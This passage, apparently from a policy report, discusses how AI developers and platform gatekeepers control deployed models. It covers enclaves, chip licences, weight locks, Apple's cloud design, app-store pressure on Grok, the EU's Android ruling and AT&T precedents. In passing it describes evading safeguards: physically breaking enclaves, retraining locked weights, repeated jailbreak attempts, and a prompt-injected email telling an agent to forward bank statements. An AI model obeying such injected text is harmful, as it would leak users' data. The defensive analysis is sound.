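These figures count from the day the developer decides to act. If it took 60 days to discover the misuse, the copy would run for an average of 75 days in total. If nobody told the developer about the misuse, the developer would keep renewing the licence.

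The enclave also needs a clock that the customer can't set back. A licence that expires after a set amount of computing, rather than on a set date, avoids this need. It limits how much work a misused copy can do, but not how long the copy stays usable. For example, a licence for 30 days of continuous work would last 120 days on a machine that was busy a quarter of the time.

### Physical access

The main weakness of this approach is that the customer has the machine in its own building. In 2025, researchers with physical access broke enclave protections on Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware. Intel and AMD responded that these protections are not designed to stop physical attacks. That may be acceptable in a guarded data centre run by a company with no interest in stealing the model, but a hostile customer can spend as long as it likes attacking the machine.

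Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that enclave-capable GPUs restrict access to their memory but don't encrypt its contents, so someone with physical access to the hardware may still recover readable weights. They also report that enclaves add roughly 10 to 20% to delay and that most AI services run without them. They have some reason to stress the gaps because they are proposing a software defence, but Anthropic's reliance on its suppliers' physical security is consistent with their concern about physical access.

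A single theft would leave the developer in the same position as if it had published the weights, because the thief could run the model without the filter or the expiry date. The more customers have the model, the more likely a theft becomes. In an invented example, if 200 customers each had a 0.5% chance of extracting the same weights, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 63%. Protection that looks good enough for one customer may therefore not be good enough for a widely sold product.

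Google's rules about locked rooms and escorted visitors probably work well with a bank, which can be sued and doesn't want a stolen model, but they would do little against a government that had decided to take one. For now, a developer should probably send customers only models whose theft it could tolerate.

### Licences and safety checks on the chip

Some researchers want to put the control into the AI chips themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that work at full speed only with a valid licence. A meter on the chip measures how much work it does, for example by counting clock cycles. When the licensed amount runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its owner gets another licence.

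Each licence would carry a signature to prevent forgery, a serial number to prevent reuse, and the identity of the one chip it unlocks. Intel already sells similar licences that unlock certain features of its processors. The difficulty is stopping a determined owner from getting around the system. O'Gara and colleagues list tampering with the meter and with the slowdown mechanism among the open problems.

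A chip licence applies to everything the chip runs, so it could in principle stop a downloaded copy of gpt-oss, which no model developer can do. But a count of clock cycles doesn't show whether a model is answering medical questions or writing ransomware. The licensing authority would have to learn about misuse in some other way, then cut off the chip's owner altogether. If the owner was a cloud company, this might also cut off thousands of innocent customers who share its chips.

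New chip designs can take several years to reach production, and manufacturers are meanwhile selling huge numbers of chips without these features. Chip licensing might matter for the models of the 2030s, but it would do very little about the open models people already run.

A 2026 forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes checking the model as well. A GPU would not load a model without a safety certificate, much as browsers warn people about websites without a valid security certificate. The post acknowledges that nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, and suggests checking instead that it is an unaltered original. The GPU would then not load versions modified to remove their refusals.

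This would also block most harmless fine-tuning, so the post suggests limiting the rule to very capable models. The post's preferred place for the check is Nvidia's driver software, which is easier to change than a chip but probably also easier to bypass. Nvidia also has no obvious reason to volunteer to make its products run fewer models.

I think the larger problem is that an unaltered model may be dangerous too. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block the simulated network attacks in the British and American tests, so an unaltered copy would pass the check and could still be used for hacking. Web certificates have a similar limitation, since a fraudulent shop can have a valid one.

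### Locks inside the model

Another way to control a delivered model is to make its weights useless without a key. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* does this by finding a small set of weights that matter a lot to the model's performance and setting them to zero. The original values are the key, and authorized users put them back to make the model work normally again.

On a test with 100 categories of images, a locked model was right 1.02% of the time, about as often as random guessing. The method also worked on language models such as BERT, but these are tiny by current standards, and it isn't clear that the result would carry over to a model like GPT-6 Astra. An attacker wouldn't need to recover the exact missing values, only to retrain the model until it was useful again.

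The lock depends on a trusted system, possibly an enclave, to guard the key. A customer who gets the key in readable form has the whole model. Ordinary encryption already makes a stolen file useless, so the lock would be most useful where most of the weights had to sit outside the enclave and only the key could stay inside.

### Who else could use the off-switch

O'Gara and colleagues warn that too much central control over chips could lead to surveillance or interference with legitimate business. A supplier could threaten to withhold a licence during a price dispute, and a government could order it to cut off a foreign hospital. If every locked server had an off-switch, a withdrawal like that of Claude Fable 5 could also affect machines inside customers' buildings abroad. The Future of Life Institute suggested that the United States could lease advanced models to its allies on such servers.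 The allies might reasonably ask who would control the server that approves each request.

The Pentagon feared that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. The fear was unfounded because Anthropic had delivered the model without a lock that would allow this, but it would have been justified if the model had needed a key that expired after 30 days.

Longer licences give customers more protection, but they also let misused copies run for longer. A misused copy keeps running for 15 days on average, and an honest customer has the same average time to look for another supplier or go to court. Shortening the licence to limit misuse also gives honest customers less time, unless the developer promises them a notice period that it can skip in an emergency, and then someone has to decide what counts as an emergency.

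Spreading control among several parties might help. Anthropic has considered letting outsiders check the trusted code and run their own key servers, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest research into licences that several parties issue together. If renewing a licence requires signatures from both the developer and a foreign regulator, either can shut the model down by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, neither can shut it down alone, so a developer that discovers real misuse has to persuade the regulator to stop signing too.

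## Apple and Google as gatekeepers for AI on phones

Apple makes the iPhone's operating system, and Google makes Android, which most other phones use. The two companies decide which AI apps people can easily install and what those apps can access and do on the phone. Competition lawyers call a company in this position a gatekeeper. The developer of an app such as ChatGPT or Claude depends on Apple and Google to reach its users on phones, even if it runs its model on its own servers with all its safeguards.

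Google also develops models, and since January 2026 it has had a deal to help Apple build the iPhone's models. Google seems to have very little say in how people use those models.

### Google's part in Apple's models

On January 12, 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration. They said in a joint statement (Google, 2026) that Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". The models would run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for private AI requests.

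This sounded as if iPhones would run a version of Gemini. When Apple presented the models in June, its executives described a smaller role for Google. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said that Apple used neither the Gemini models that Google offers its customers nor Google's app code, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Amar Subramanya, who works on AI at Apple, said the company had trained the models on proprietary data and refined them with Gemini's outputs. This technique, called distillation, lets one model learn from another's answers without copying its weights.

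| Apple model | Size or purpose | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion parameters | On the device |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time | On Apple's most capable devices |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Fast answers to harder requests | Apple's servers |
| ADM 3 Cloud | Making and editing images | Apple's servers |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Complex reasoning and tasks that use other software | Nvidia chips in Google's cloud |

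Subramanya described the training of only the first four models. He compared the fifth, Cloud Pro, to Google's best models in quality, but it is less clear how Apple trained it. Apple also writes that all five started from "a common initial foundation" but doesn't say where that foundation came from. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of Gemini is in Apple's weights.

Apple decides which subjects its models should handle carefully, trains them to do so, and runs separate guardrail models for different languages. Native speakers help it look for weaknesses. Google may still have influenced how Apple's models behave, since a model that learns from Gemini's answers could also pick up some of Gemini's refusals. But Apple can retrain its models or change the guardrails later.

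The joint statement contains no restrictions on use, and if the contract has any, the companies haven't published them. Google could decline to help with the next generation of models, which is also the main power Anthropic kept over the Pentagon. It could presumably stop running the machines for Cloud Pro, but the other four models don't need Google's cloud.

### How Private Cloud Compute works

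An iPhone first decides whether its own models can handle a request. If they can't, it encrypts the request and sends it to a server, but only after the server has proved by attestation that it is running software Apple approved. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements for the system:

- Stateless computation: the server uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards.
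- Enforceable guarantees: the technology itself enforces the privacy promises, so they don't depend on staff following a policy.
- No privileged runtime access: administrators have no special way to read requests while the server is working.
- Non-targetability: an attacker can't single out one person's requests without attacking the system much more widely.
- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can check that the servers run the software Apple has published.

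Apple originally ran the system only on its own chips in its own data centres. For Cloud Pro, it extended the system to Google's cloud, using security features from Nvidia, Intel and Google. Apple keeps a permanent record of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the system. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, Apple requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so a fault or dishonesty at Google alone shouldn't be enough to make an iPhone trust a compromised server.

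Google owns the machines but shouldn't be able to read the requests. It presumably knows how busy the machines are, but under the arrangement it has no say over the software. A bank that rents ordinary servers from Google has much weaker protection against Google.

This is still mostly Apple's account of its own system. Apple plans to publish the software and let researchers examine working servers, which is much better than asking people to trust it. But in June it announced that the Google version would reach full protection only gradually, during a summer preview. The system also uses Intel and Nvidia technology of the kind that researchers with physical access broke in 2025, and these machines are in Google's buildings. Apple says it doesn't rely on those protections alone. *Apple adds new popup for AI features* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that Apple also shows users a notice when a feature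 sends data to Google's cloud.

### Privacy and the missing logs

Apple runs the serving software, so it has most of the control that Anthropic loses on a classified network. It can block an answer, replace a guardrail, withdraw a model and check that the right software is running. But Apple designed the system so that the company can't see how people use it.

Suppose somebody sends Siri, Apple's assistant, several hundred variations of a request for ransomware. A guardrail model on the server can score each one and block the answer. But the server keeps no record of earlier attempts, so Apple lacks the logs that Anthropic relies on to detect such attacks, and it won't find out if the last variation works.

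Google now logs every request its cloud customers send to Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra, while Apple promises that nobody stores requests to Cloud Pro, which may run in the same buildings. The difference makes some sense because Google's customers can send a model almost any prompt and build products on it, while people reach Cloud Pro through Siri and other Apple features, which give them less room to experiment. Still, Apple built Cloud Pro to carry out tasks with other software, and it advertises quality close to that of Google's best models.

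Apple has to learn about failures in other ways, by testing the models itself and asking users for feedback. According to MacRumors, code in an October test version of Apple's TV software contained a setting that would let Apple collect people's text and audio interactions with Siri to "help improve foundation models". Apple had written in June that it doesn't train its foundation models on user interactions, so the setting is presumably either an opt-in exception or a way of testing the models. Either way, someone using Siri to write malware is unlikely to turn the setting on.

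One possible compromise is for Apple to collect only the total number of requests its guardrail models block, as a developer could with a locked server in a customer's building. These totals might show Apple that a new jailbreak was spreading. Apple's announcements don't describe this, and collecting even anonymous totals would complicate a simple promise to keep nothing.

For now Apple's choice seems reasonable. Siri handles messages, calendars and photos for a huge number of people, and leaking them would do more obvious harm than an occasional bad answer. The choice will become harder to defend if a model on these servers gets good enough at hacking that one undetected user could do serious damage with it.

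### What an app maker can switch off

Other companies' apps can use the models already on the phone. Apple opened its on-device model to app makers in 2025 through a set of tools called the Foundation Models framework. By default, the framework screens both the prompt and the answer, and returns an error to the app if either fails the screening.

An app maker can choose a looser setting for work on text that the user supplies, such as summarising a news story about a murder. The setting doesn't remove the refusals that Apple trained into the model, so the model may still decline. The app maker can also write its own instructions, add stricter filters, or train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises the model. It needs Apple's permission to distribute an adapter. It can't replace the underlying weights or turn off every safeguard.

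An adapter might weaken the model's refusals, as other fine-tuning sometimes does. Apple sets rules on acceptable use, but requests to the on-device model stay on the phone, so Apple has to enforce those rules mainly by reviewing apps before release.

Google's equivalent is Gemini Nano, a small model that comes with many Android phones. Apps reach it through AICore, the part of Android that manages the model and its safety features. App makers choose the prompts and can add their own filters, but they can't edit the phone's copy of Nano, which all apps share. Google's general list of prohibited AI uses also applies.

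In macOS 27, the current version of its Mac software, Apple removed the single switch for turning off all its AI features, so device owners have less choice. MacRumors reports that someone has since published a free tool that disables the features and deletes the models.

These safeguards apply only to Apple's and Google's own models. An app maker can instead include a small open-weight model in its app, with the refusals intact or removed. Apple's and Google's filters don't cover that model, so the only check left is the store's review of the app. Including another model is easy enough that the guardrails on Apple's 3-billion-parameter model mainly help app makers who want them.

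### Grok and the app stores

In January 2026, users of the social network X were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of women and children from photographs of real people. *Apple Threatens Removal of Grok AI App Over Sexualized Deepfake Scandal* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, puts the number of sexualised images in the millions. Part of the entry is AI-generated, but it refers to work by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

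Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until Musk dealt with the problem, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office in *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*. X first responded by limiting image generation for people who didn't pay. Paying users could still make the images, according to MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026).

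Apple kept both apps in its store but privately pressured the companies. Its letter to the senators became public in April, when NBC News obtained it. Apple wrote that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but that Grok had not, according to MacTech (2026). Apple rejected an update to the Grok app and warned that it might remove the app. It approved a later version after xAI made more changes.

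iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* noted in April that Google had published no reply to the senators, so it is unclear whether Google did anything similar.

Apple's threat to remove Grok from the App Store probably helped. xAI made further changes after Apple rejected an earlier fix as inadequate. But governments and the press were also putting pressure on Musk's companies at the time, so it is hard to know how much credit Apple deserves. Some of Grok's new restrictions were also easy to get around, according to MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026). Apple said in its letter that Grok had improved, but its own judgement is weaker evidence than a count of harmful images before and after the changes.

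App review is also an awkward way to control a model. Grok makes its images on xAI's servers, and the app mostly passes requests and pictures back and forth. Apple's reviewers can test the app when xAI submits it, but xAI can change the model afterward without sending Apple anything. Apple can't see users' requests, adjust xAI's filters or ban a particular user. Its main sanctions are refusing an update and removing the app, and removal would also take the app away from everyone who uses it for harmless things.

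Even removing an app from the store has limited effect. People can still use Grok and X in a web browser, on the same phone or on a desktop computer, and Apple doesn't review websites. A removed app also generally keeps working for people who have already installed it. Android users can install apps from outside Google's store (sideloading). The EU requires Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones, but Apple still checks the apps they offer through a process that the European Commission is investigating, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026).

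Android has a stronger tool in Play Protect, Google's built-in scanner for harmful apps, which can disable an app already on someone's phone. Wolters Kluwer notes that Google's automatic detection of abuse has a record of false alarms. Play Protect would also do nothing about a website.

So the stores can't keep a determined person away from Grok. They have more influence over xAI, which would lose new users and some of its income if it lost access to the iPhone. A small developer without a well-known website would have even more to lose. The owner of a site built only to undress people in photographs may not care, because the site can advertise elsewhere and never needed an app.

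According to AppleInsider, the senators also complained that the stores had moved much faster to remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, when the government pressured them. This suggests that the stores don't reserve their power for the most harmful apps.

### The competition objection

A gatekeeper that sells its own AI has a reason to judge rivals' AI unsafe. Bruegel (2026), a think tank in Brussels, explains that rivals can't avoid the gatekeeper because most people carry only one phone, and an AI company needs access to that phone to serve them.

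Google had reserved many of Android's most useful functions for Gemini. A user could say "Hey Google" and have Gemini open a food delivery app and order dinner. A rival assistant could answer questions inside its own app but couldn't do most of this. Around 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android phones, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper must give competitors the same access to its operating system as its own services get. On January 27, 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what this means for AI on Android. Google complained the same day that such rules were often "driven by competitor grievances" (Android Authority, 2026). The Commission published draft measures in April and a binding decision on July 16. Google must open 11 features to rivals for free, but for five of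 them it may require rivals to get certified first.

| Google may require certification | No certification |
|---|---|
| Operating other apps in a background window | Starting an assistant with the home button |
| Carrying out set tasks in apps, such as sending a message | Starting an assistant with a spoken phrase |
| Changing the phone's settings | Live input from the microphone, camera and screen |
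| Searching data that apps store on the phone | Using Google's on-device models, including Gemini Nano |
| Making suggestions based on what the user is doing | Running the rival's own models on the phone |
| | Working in the background |

The decision also lets rivals share their on-device models with other apps. Several apps could then depend on the safeguards of a model that neither Google nor the app makers trained.

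### Google's security reply

Google's fullest reply is *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, published on August 5 by two of its security executives (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026). Their main technical worry is indirect prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or message take over an AI agent. For example, an email that an agent is asked to summarise might contain an instruction to forward the user's bank statements. Such an instruction can cause more damage when the agent can do more on the phone.

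Kleidermacher and Liderman object most strongly to the right-hand column of the table. They argue that the decision gives unvetted apps continuous background access to the microphone and screen, which malware authors would love to have. The Commission answers that rivals get this access only under the same conditions of user consent and awareness that apply to Google. Those conditions may not help someone who is on the phone with a scammer, since the scammer will tell them to press "Allow".

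Google and the Commission also disagree about certification. Google says the decision forces it to let users bypass the process and give an uncertified app powers such as controlling other apps. The Commission says users can always consent to access for the assistants they choose. Both seem to be describing the same rule, but they differ on how well ordinary people can judge the risk.

Google's concern about live microphone and screen access is convincing, but the rest of its evidence is weaker. It cites figures for fraud on phones, including a Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimate of $442 billion in losses in one year. These figures show that fraud is a serious problem, but they don't show that rival assistants would make it worse. Twelve outside experts signed the post, but several work for companies that test or certify products and might earn money from stricter certification.

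Gemini is also vulnerable to prompt injection. Even an assistant that Google built and vetted can obey a hidden instruction, so the danger justifies limits on what every assistant may do. It justifies excluding rivals only if Google's own protection is much better, and the post offers no comparison. Google can reasonably claim to have better information, because it sees threats across all of Android, and it can act on them quickly. But the Commission had reasons to be wary of Google's judgement. In July it fined Google a total of €890 million in two other cases, one about Google favouring its own services in search, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026).

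Apple supported Google in this dispute. In its response to the draft measures, Apple (2026) warned of accidental audio recording and "unjustifiable privacy and security risks". Apple faces the same law on the iPhone, so it had an interest in the outcome.

Apple had also announced that iOS 27 would launch in the EU without the new Siri. It said the law would force it to give any AI system almost unlimited access to a user's device, and that regulators had rejected its proposal for a "Trusted System Agent" through which other assistants could safely use the same functions. The Commission says Apple failed to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards, then asked for a blanket exemption. MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) reports both accounts, but it is hard to choose between them without seeing Apple's proposal.

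### Who certifies the rivals

The final decision gave a significant concession to Google, which writes the terms of the certification program, approves the independent bodies that can also certify assistants, and can revoke a certificate. Google may also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of severe and immediate harm to users.

This arrangement is quite useful for safety because two companies could stop a harmful assistant, and each would see things the other couldn't. A rival such as OpenAI would still run its model on its own servers, keep its own logs and ban its own users. Google could separately cut off the assistant's access to other apps if it started taking money from people's bank accounts without permission.

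Google competes with every company it would be certifying. Wolters Kluwer points out that some of the criteria are too vague for the Commission to test, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Another criterion is advanced reasoning that lets an assistant act autonomously on what a user wants. This is odd for a safety program, because an assistant that did less on its own might well be safer.

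The Commission had been much stricter with Apple in an earlier decision about connecting other companies' devices to iPhones. It held that a gatekeeper couldn't choose who benefits from access, or refuse a company merely because it distrusted that company. Wolters Kluwer thinks the Commission most likely changed its approach because it considers AI agents riskier than those devices. If so, the Commission had partly accepted Google's argument, although Google was still complaining that its concerns had been ignored.

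Kleidermacher and Liderman want Google to have the final say even when an independent body certifies an assistant. Independent certifiers would be a better check on Google if it couldn't overrule them, but a certifier that earns fees from AI companies may be too lenient. A sensible compromise would let Google suspend an assistant immediately in an emergency but require it to justify the suspension to someone outside the company within days. The decision provides for appeals, but Google appoints the body that hears them.

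Google appealed to the EU's General Court in late September. According to Macfarlanes, it has reportedly asked the court to suspend only a separate order to share search data, so the Android deadlines still apply. Google must open most of the features by August 1, 2027, and it has another year to let several assistants listen at once for their own spoken phrases. If it doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual worldwide revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*.

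Rivals haven't gained any of this access yet. Google must publish draft certification terms by February 1, 2027, and final ones by May 1. The terms should show whether Google is holding rivals to a standard that Gemini could also meet.

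## AT&T's control of equipment attached to the telephone network

Google wants the final say over which assistants may operate other apps on an Android phone. AT&T once had similar control over what Americans could attach to their telephones. Its Bell System provided local service for more than 80% of the country's telephones, and its subsidiary Western Electric made equipment for the network. AT&T argued that other firms' devices could damage the network, endanger its workers and disrupt other people's calls.

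Regulators and courts examined this claim for about three decades, so it is one of the better-tested versions of the argument that one supplier must have control to ensure safety and quality.

### The Hush-A-Phone and the Carterfone

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone so people nearby couldn't hear the person talking. More than 125,000 went into use after 1921. But AT&T's tariff, the terms it filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), banned any attachment that the telephone company hadn't supplied. AT&T claimed the right to cut off customers who used one.

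The manufacturer complained to the FCC in 1948. AT&T's only claim of physical harm was that the cup was clumsy and would cause people to leave their telephones off the hook more often. The FCC called this claim largely conjectural, but it found that the cup could make a voice up to 13 decibels quieter and somewhat distorted. It upheld the ban on that basis in December 1955.

An appeals court overturned the FCC's decision. Bazelon (1956), in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America*, pointed out that the muffled voice affected only the two people on the call. AT&T also didn't object to customers cupping a hand over the mouthpiece, which could distort the voice just as much. The court held that subscribers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". Bazelon added that it seemed unfair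 for AT&T to sell its own equipment until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for permission. The FCC had taken more than four years to decide the case after hearing the final arguments.

AT&T then allowed some harmless devices, but not those that needed a direct electrical connection or linked the telephone to another communications system. The second exclusion covered the Carterfone, a cradle that held an ordinary telephone handset and connected the call to a two-way radio. People on oil rigs could use it to talk to their families. AT&T didn't sell an equivalent, but it threatened to suspend service on lines with a Carterfone, according to History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, ATT and the FCC 1948-1967*.

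AT&T told the FCC that it was responsible for the whole system and therefore needed "absolute control" over the quality, installation and maintenance of every part. It argued that outside equipment would divide that responsibility, and that the equipment's makers would resist improvements to the network that made their products obsolete.

The FCC's hearing examiner found that the Carterfone did no material harm, but wanted to keep the general ban because other devices might. The commissioners disagreed because nobody had shown that this risk was substantial. *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (Johnson, 1968), the FCC's decision, allowed AT&T to stop devices that actually caused harm and to set reasonable technical standards, but not to ban harmless devices along with harmful ones. If AT&T improved the network, it could revise the standards, and owners of old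 devices would have to rebuild them or stop using them.

AT&T said it hadn't known that the Carterfone was harmless. The FCC considered this irrelevant, because AT&T had banned the device without regard to its effects.

### A box between the customer and the network

AT&T replaced the ban with a condition that took effect in January 1969. Customers could connect their own equipment electrically, but only through a protective connecting arrangement, a box that AT&T supplied and rented to them. The part that sent dialling signals, usually the telephone itself, also had to come from AT&T.

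The FCC's *American Telephone and Telegraph Co. (A.T.&T.) "Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968) let these terms take effect without approving them. The FCC reasoned that the Carterfone decision gave customers a right to add equipment to the telephone system, but not to replace parts of it. Johnson dissented, comparing AT&T to an electric company that insisted on supplying everyone's toasters.

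The boxes were expensive for small users. In the online discussion *Exactly What Was Carterfone?*, Higdon (1992) recalled that connecting an answering machine at home cost $100 for installation and $5.50 a month, or almost $300 over three years. This is one customer's memory, but Pacific Telephone expected to collect about $1.3 million from installation alone in 1974, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Interim Opinion and Order* (1974). The utilities argued that the people who made protection necessary should pay for it. California's regulator kept the requirement for the time being but made the charges refundable. It also let customers connect directly, after certifying their equipment, if the telephone company hadn't provided a suitable box within 30 days.

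The best evidence about whether the boxes were necessary comes from the Justice Department's 1974 suit to break up AT&T. After hearing the government's case, Greene (1981), in *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co*, found evidence that AT&T had never been able to show empirically that the boxes prevented actual harm. The boxes also didn't protect against all the recognised dangers. Bell didn't require a box when it installed equipment that Western Electric had bought from an outside manufacturer, but customers who bought the identical equipment themselves had to rent one.

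AT&T could instead have certified equipment that met technical standards, and by 1971 its own engineers had proposed ways to do this. The government's evidence indicated that AT&T opposed the idea because it feared for its revenue and market position.

Greene's ruling was provisional because AT&T hadn't finished presenting its defence, and the company settled before the trial ended. Some of the government's witnesses also conceded that substandard equipment could harm the network. The possible harms ranged from dangerous voltages to barely audible noise.

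An answering machine that Phonemate wanted to sell showed that AT&T was right about the risk. The FCC assumed that the machine couldn't hurt anything because it ran on four batteries. But Phonemate had designed it badly, and under the right circumstances it could cause harm, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*. AT&T agreed to supply protective circuitry that Phonemate would build into every machine. A manufacturer could therefore include the protection in its product, and the customer didn't have to rent a separate box.

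In April 1973, state regulators reported on 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' equipment and concluded that the equipment had lowered the quality of service. Five weeks later, the FCC reviewed the data and found no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own. Complaints about outside equipment mean little without the failure rate of AT&T's equipment for comparison. The FCC's review still couldn't show how customers' equipment would perform without protective boxes, because AT&T's tariff generally required them for electrical connections at the time.

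### Standards and registration under Part 68

In October 1975 the FCC adopted a registration program, which became Part 68 of its rules. Once a manufacturer had registered a model by showing that it met published technical requirements, customers could plug any unit of that model directly into the network. They could still connect unregistered equipment through one of AT&T's boxes.

Part 68 defines harm as electrical hazards to telephone workers, damage to the network's equipment, faults in billing, or worse service for other people. It excludes worse service for the user or the person at the other end of the call. Bazelon drew essentially the same distinction in 1956.

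The FCC required the telephone companies to register their own equipment too, because it worried that they could otherwise use the registration process to hinder competitors. There was evidence that equal treatment affected AT&T's view of the risks. According to the government in the break-up case, AT&T asked the FCC to relax technical standards that AT&T had itself proposed, once those standards were going to apply to Bell equipment as well. Greene didn't count this against AT&T, because companies are generally free to lobby regulators.

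State regulators and telephone companies challenged the program in court. The Fourth Circuit's *North Carolina Utilities Commission et al., Petitioners, v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977) upheld it two to one. AT&T at first estimated that compliance would cost it $350 million. After the FCC simplified the rules and exempted almost all the carriers' existing equipment, AT&T reduced its estimate to $94 million for the first year.

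The dissenting judge, Emory Widener, was more concerned about household telephone bills. Telephone companies charged businesses high prices for equipment and used the money to keep basic home service cheap. If businesses bought elsewhere, households might have to pay more. Widener cited state regulators' estimate that this could cost consumers $360 million to $740 million a year by 1980. The majority replied that regulators could subsidise home service in other ways, such as charging businesses more for their lines. AT&T's control of equipment had therefore been useful as a way to subsidise home service, even if it did little to protect the network.

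The Supreme Court declined to hear the case later in 1977, and direct connection spread afterward. Nobody seems to have documented serious, widespread harm to the network from registered equipment. This is weaker evidence than a measured failure rate, but millions of people went on to plug in answering machines, fax machines and modems, so a serious problem would have been hard to miss. In 2000 the FCC decided to hand most of the technical standards to an industry body and let manufacturers declare that their own products complied. It probably would not have done this if registered telephones had been damaging the network.

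### Punch cards and television antennas

American courts had already dealt with a similar argument about quality in an antitrust case. IBM leased its tabulating machines on the condition that customers use only IBM's punch cards. IBM said that poorly made cards would cause errors and jams, and that customers would blame the machines.

In *IBM v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court accepted that the punch cards had to be accurate but rejected the claim that only IBM could make them. The federal government had been making its own cards for the machines it leased from IBM, and they worked satisfactorily. The Court held that IBM could warn customers about bad cards and require cards that met its specifications, but couldn't require customers to buy the cards from IBM.

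A supplier has a better argument for requiring customers to buy its services when hardly anyone else can do the work. In the early 1950s, Jerrold Electronics sold equipment for community antenna systems, which brought television to towns with poor reception. Jerrold sold only complete systems and required customers to buy its installation and maintenance services.

In *United States v. Jerrold Electronics* (1960), a federal court in Pennsylvania found Jerrold's conditions reasonable at first, because the equipment was delicate, few technicians understood it, and conspicuous failures could have ruined both Jerrold and the new industry. That justification disappeared as more people learned to build and maintain the systems. The court held that Jerrold had kept its conditions in place for too long, though it couldn't identify exactly when they became unlawful. The Supreme Court affirmed the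 judgment in 1961.

The Jerrold decision seems relevant to new AI models. When Kimi K2 first ran on vLLM, faults in the software made the model look much worse than it was. A developer could reasonably restrict hosting for a few months while it helped other companies fix the software. It would have a harder time defending the same restriction two years later, when those companies could pass its tests. A court usually decides whether the restriction is still justified only after the fact, so a developer has little reason to end it early.

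### Separate subsidiaries and the break-up

Part 68 let outside equipment onto the network, but AT&T still competed with companies that needed the network to reach their customers. This was a growing problem in computer services, where AT&T could give its own service better connections or use income from its telephone monopolies to sell that service below cost.

A 1956 settlement kept AT&T largely out of unregulated businesses. In 1980 the FCC opened the way for it to sell computer services and customer equipment, but only through a separate subsidiary. The subsidiary had its own staff and accounts, and had to get network services on the same terms as its competitors. Critics said the separation duplicated work and kept AT&T from building useful features, such as voice mail, into the network. The FCC came to largely agree, and in 1986 it moved to replace the separation requirement with rules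 on accounting and equal access. A federal appeals court rejected much of its reasoning in 1990.

In the case that led to AT&T's break-up, the Justice Department charged that the company used its local monopolies to obstruct long-distance competitors. For example, AT&T refused some connections until the FCC ordered it to provide them. *Supplemented Statement of Mark Rosenblum* lists the government's charges, including that AT&T kept "shifting from one anticompetitive activity to another". This helps explain why the government wanted to change AT&T's incentives by breaking it up instead of writing another rule against each tactic. Several witnesses, including a former head of the FCC bureau that regulated telephone companies, testified that the agency might be unable to regulate a company as large and complex as AT&T.

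AT&T agreed to a settlement on January 8, 1982, and gave up its local telephone companies on January 1, 1984. It kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and its research laboratories. The new local companies had to give every long-distance carrier equal access and could not offer most long-distance service or make equipment.

Greene received more than 600 comments on the settlement, and many objected to parts of it. Critics expected higher local bills, lost economies of scale and confusion about whom to call when something broke. The Defense Department, which had relied on a single company to plan and repair the national network, worried about coordinating many companies in an emergency.

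The break-up did little for the safety of attached equipment, because Part 68 had already dealt with that. It was an expensive way to address AT&T's use of its monopoly to discriminate against competitors.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The telephone cases are most useful when a company keeps running a system that others want to connect to. Google's position on Android is a close match, and Part 68 suggests that Gemini should have to meet the same requirements as its rivals.

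The cases also weaken a developer's claim that only it can run its model properly. By the reasoning in the IBM case, the developer should state what a good host must do and let others try to meet that standard. Moonshot already does this for quality through its tests.

AT&T kept control of the network after the Carterfone decision. It could disconnect a faulty modem that disrupted the lines, and the FCC relied on this power when it held that standards and the removal of harmful devices would provide enough protection. A developer that gives away its model's weights can't disconnect people who run the model on their own hardware. Attaching an answering machine to the network is therefore more like building an app on a developer's API than downloading a model.

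The harm also falls on different people. A bad telephone could damage AT&T's equipment or disturb its other customers, so AT&T had good reason to look for the problem and would often notice it. Ransomware written with an AI model might shut down a hospital that has no connection with the developer or the host. The host's own service would keep working perfectly, so the host might never learn about the attack. Bazelon's rule wouldn't protect such a use, which would plainly be a "public detriment", but the use would be hard to detect.

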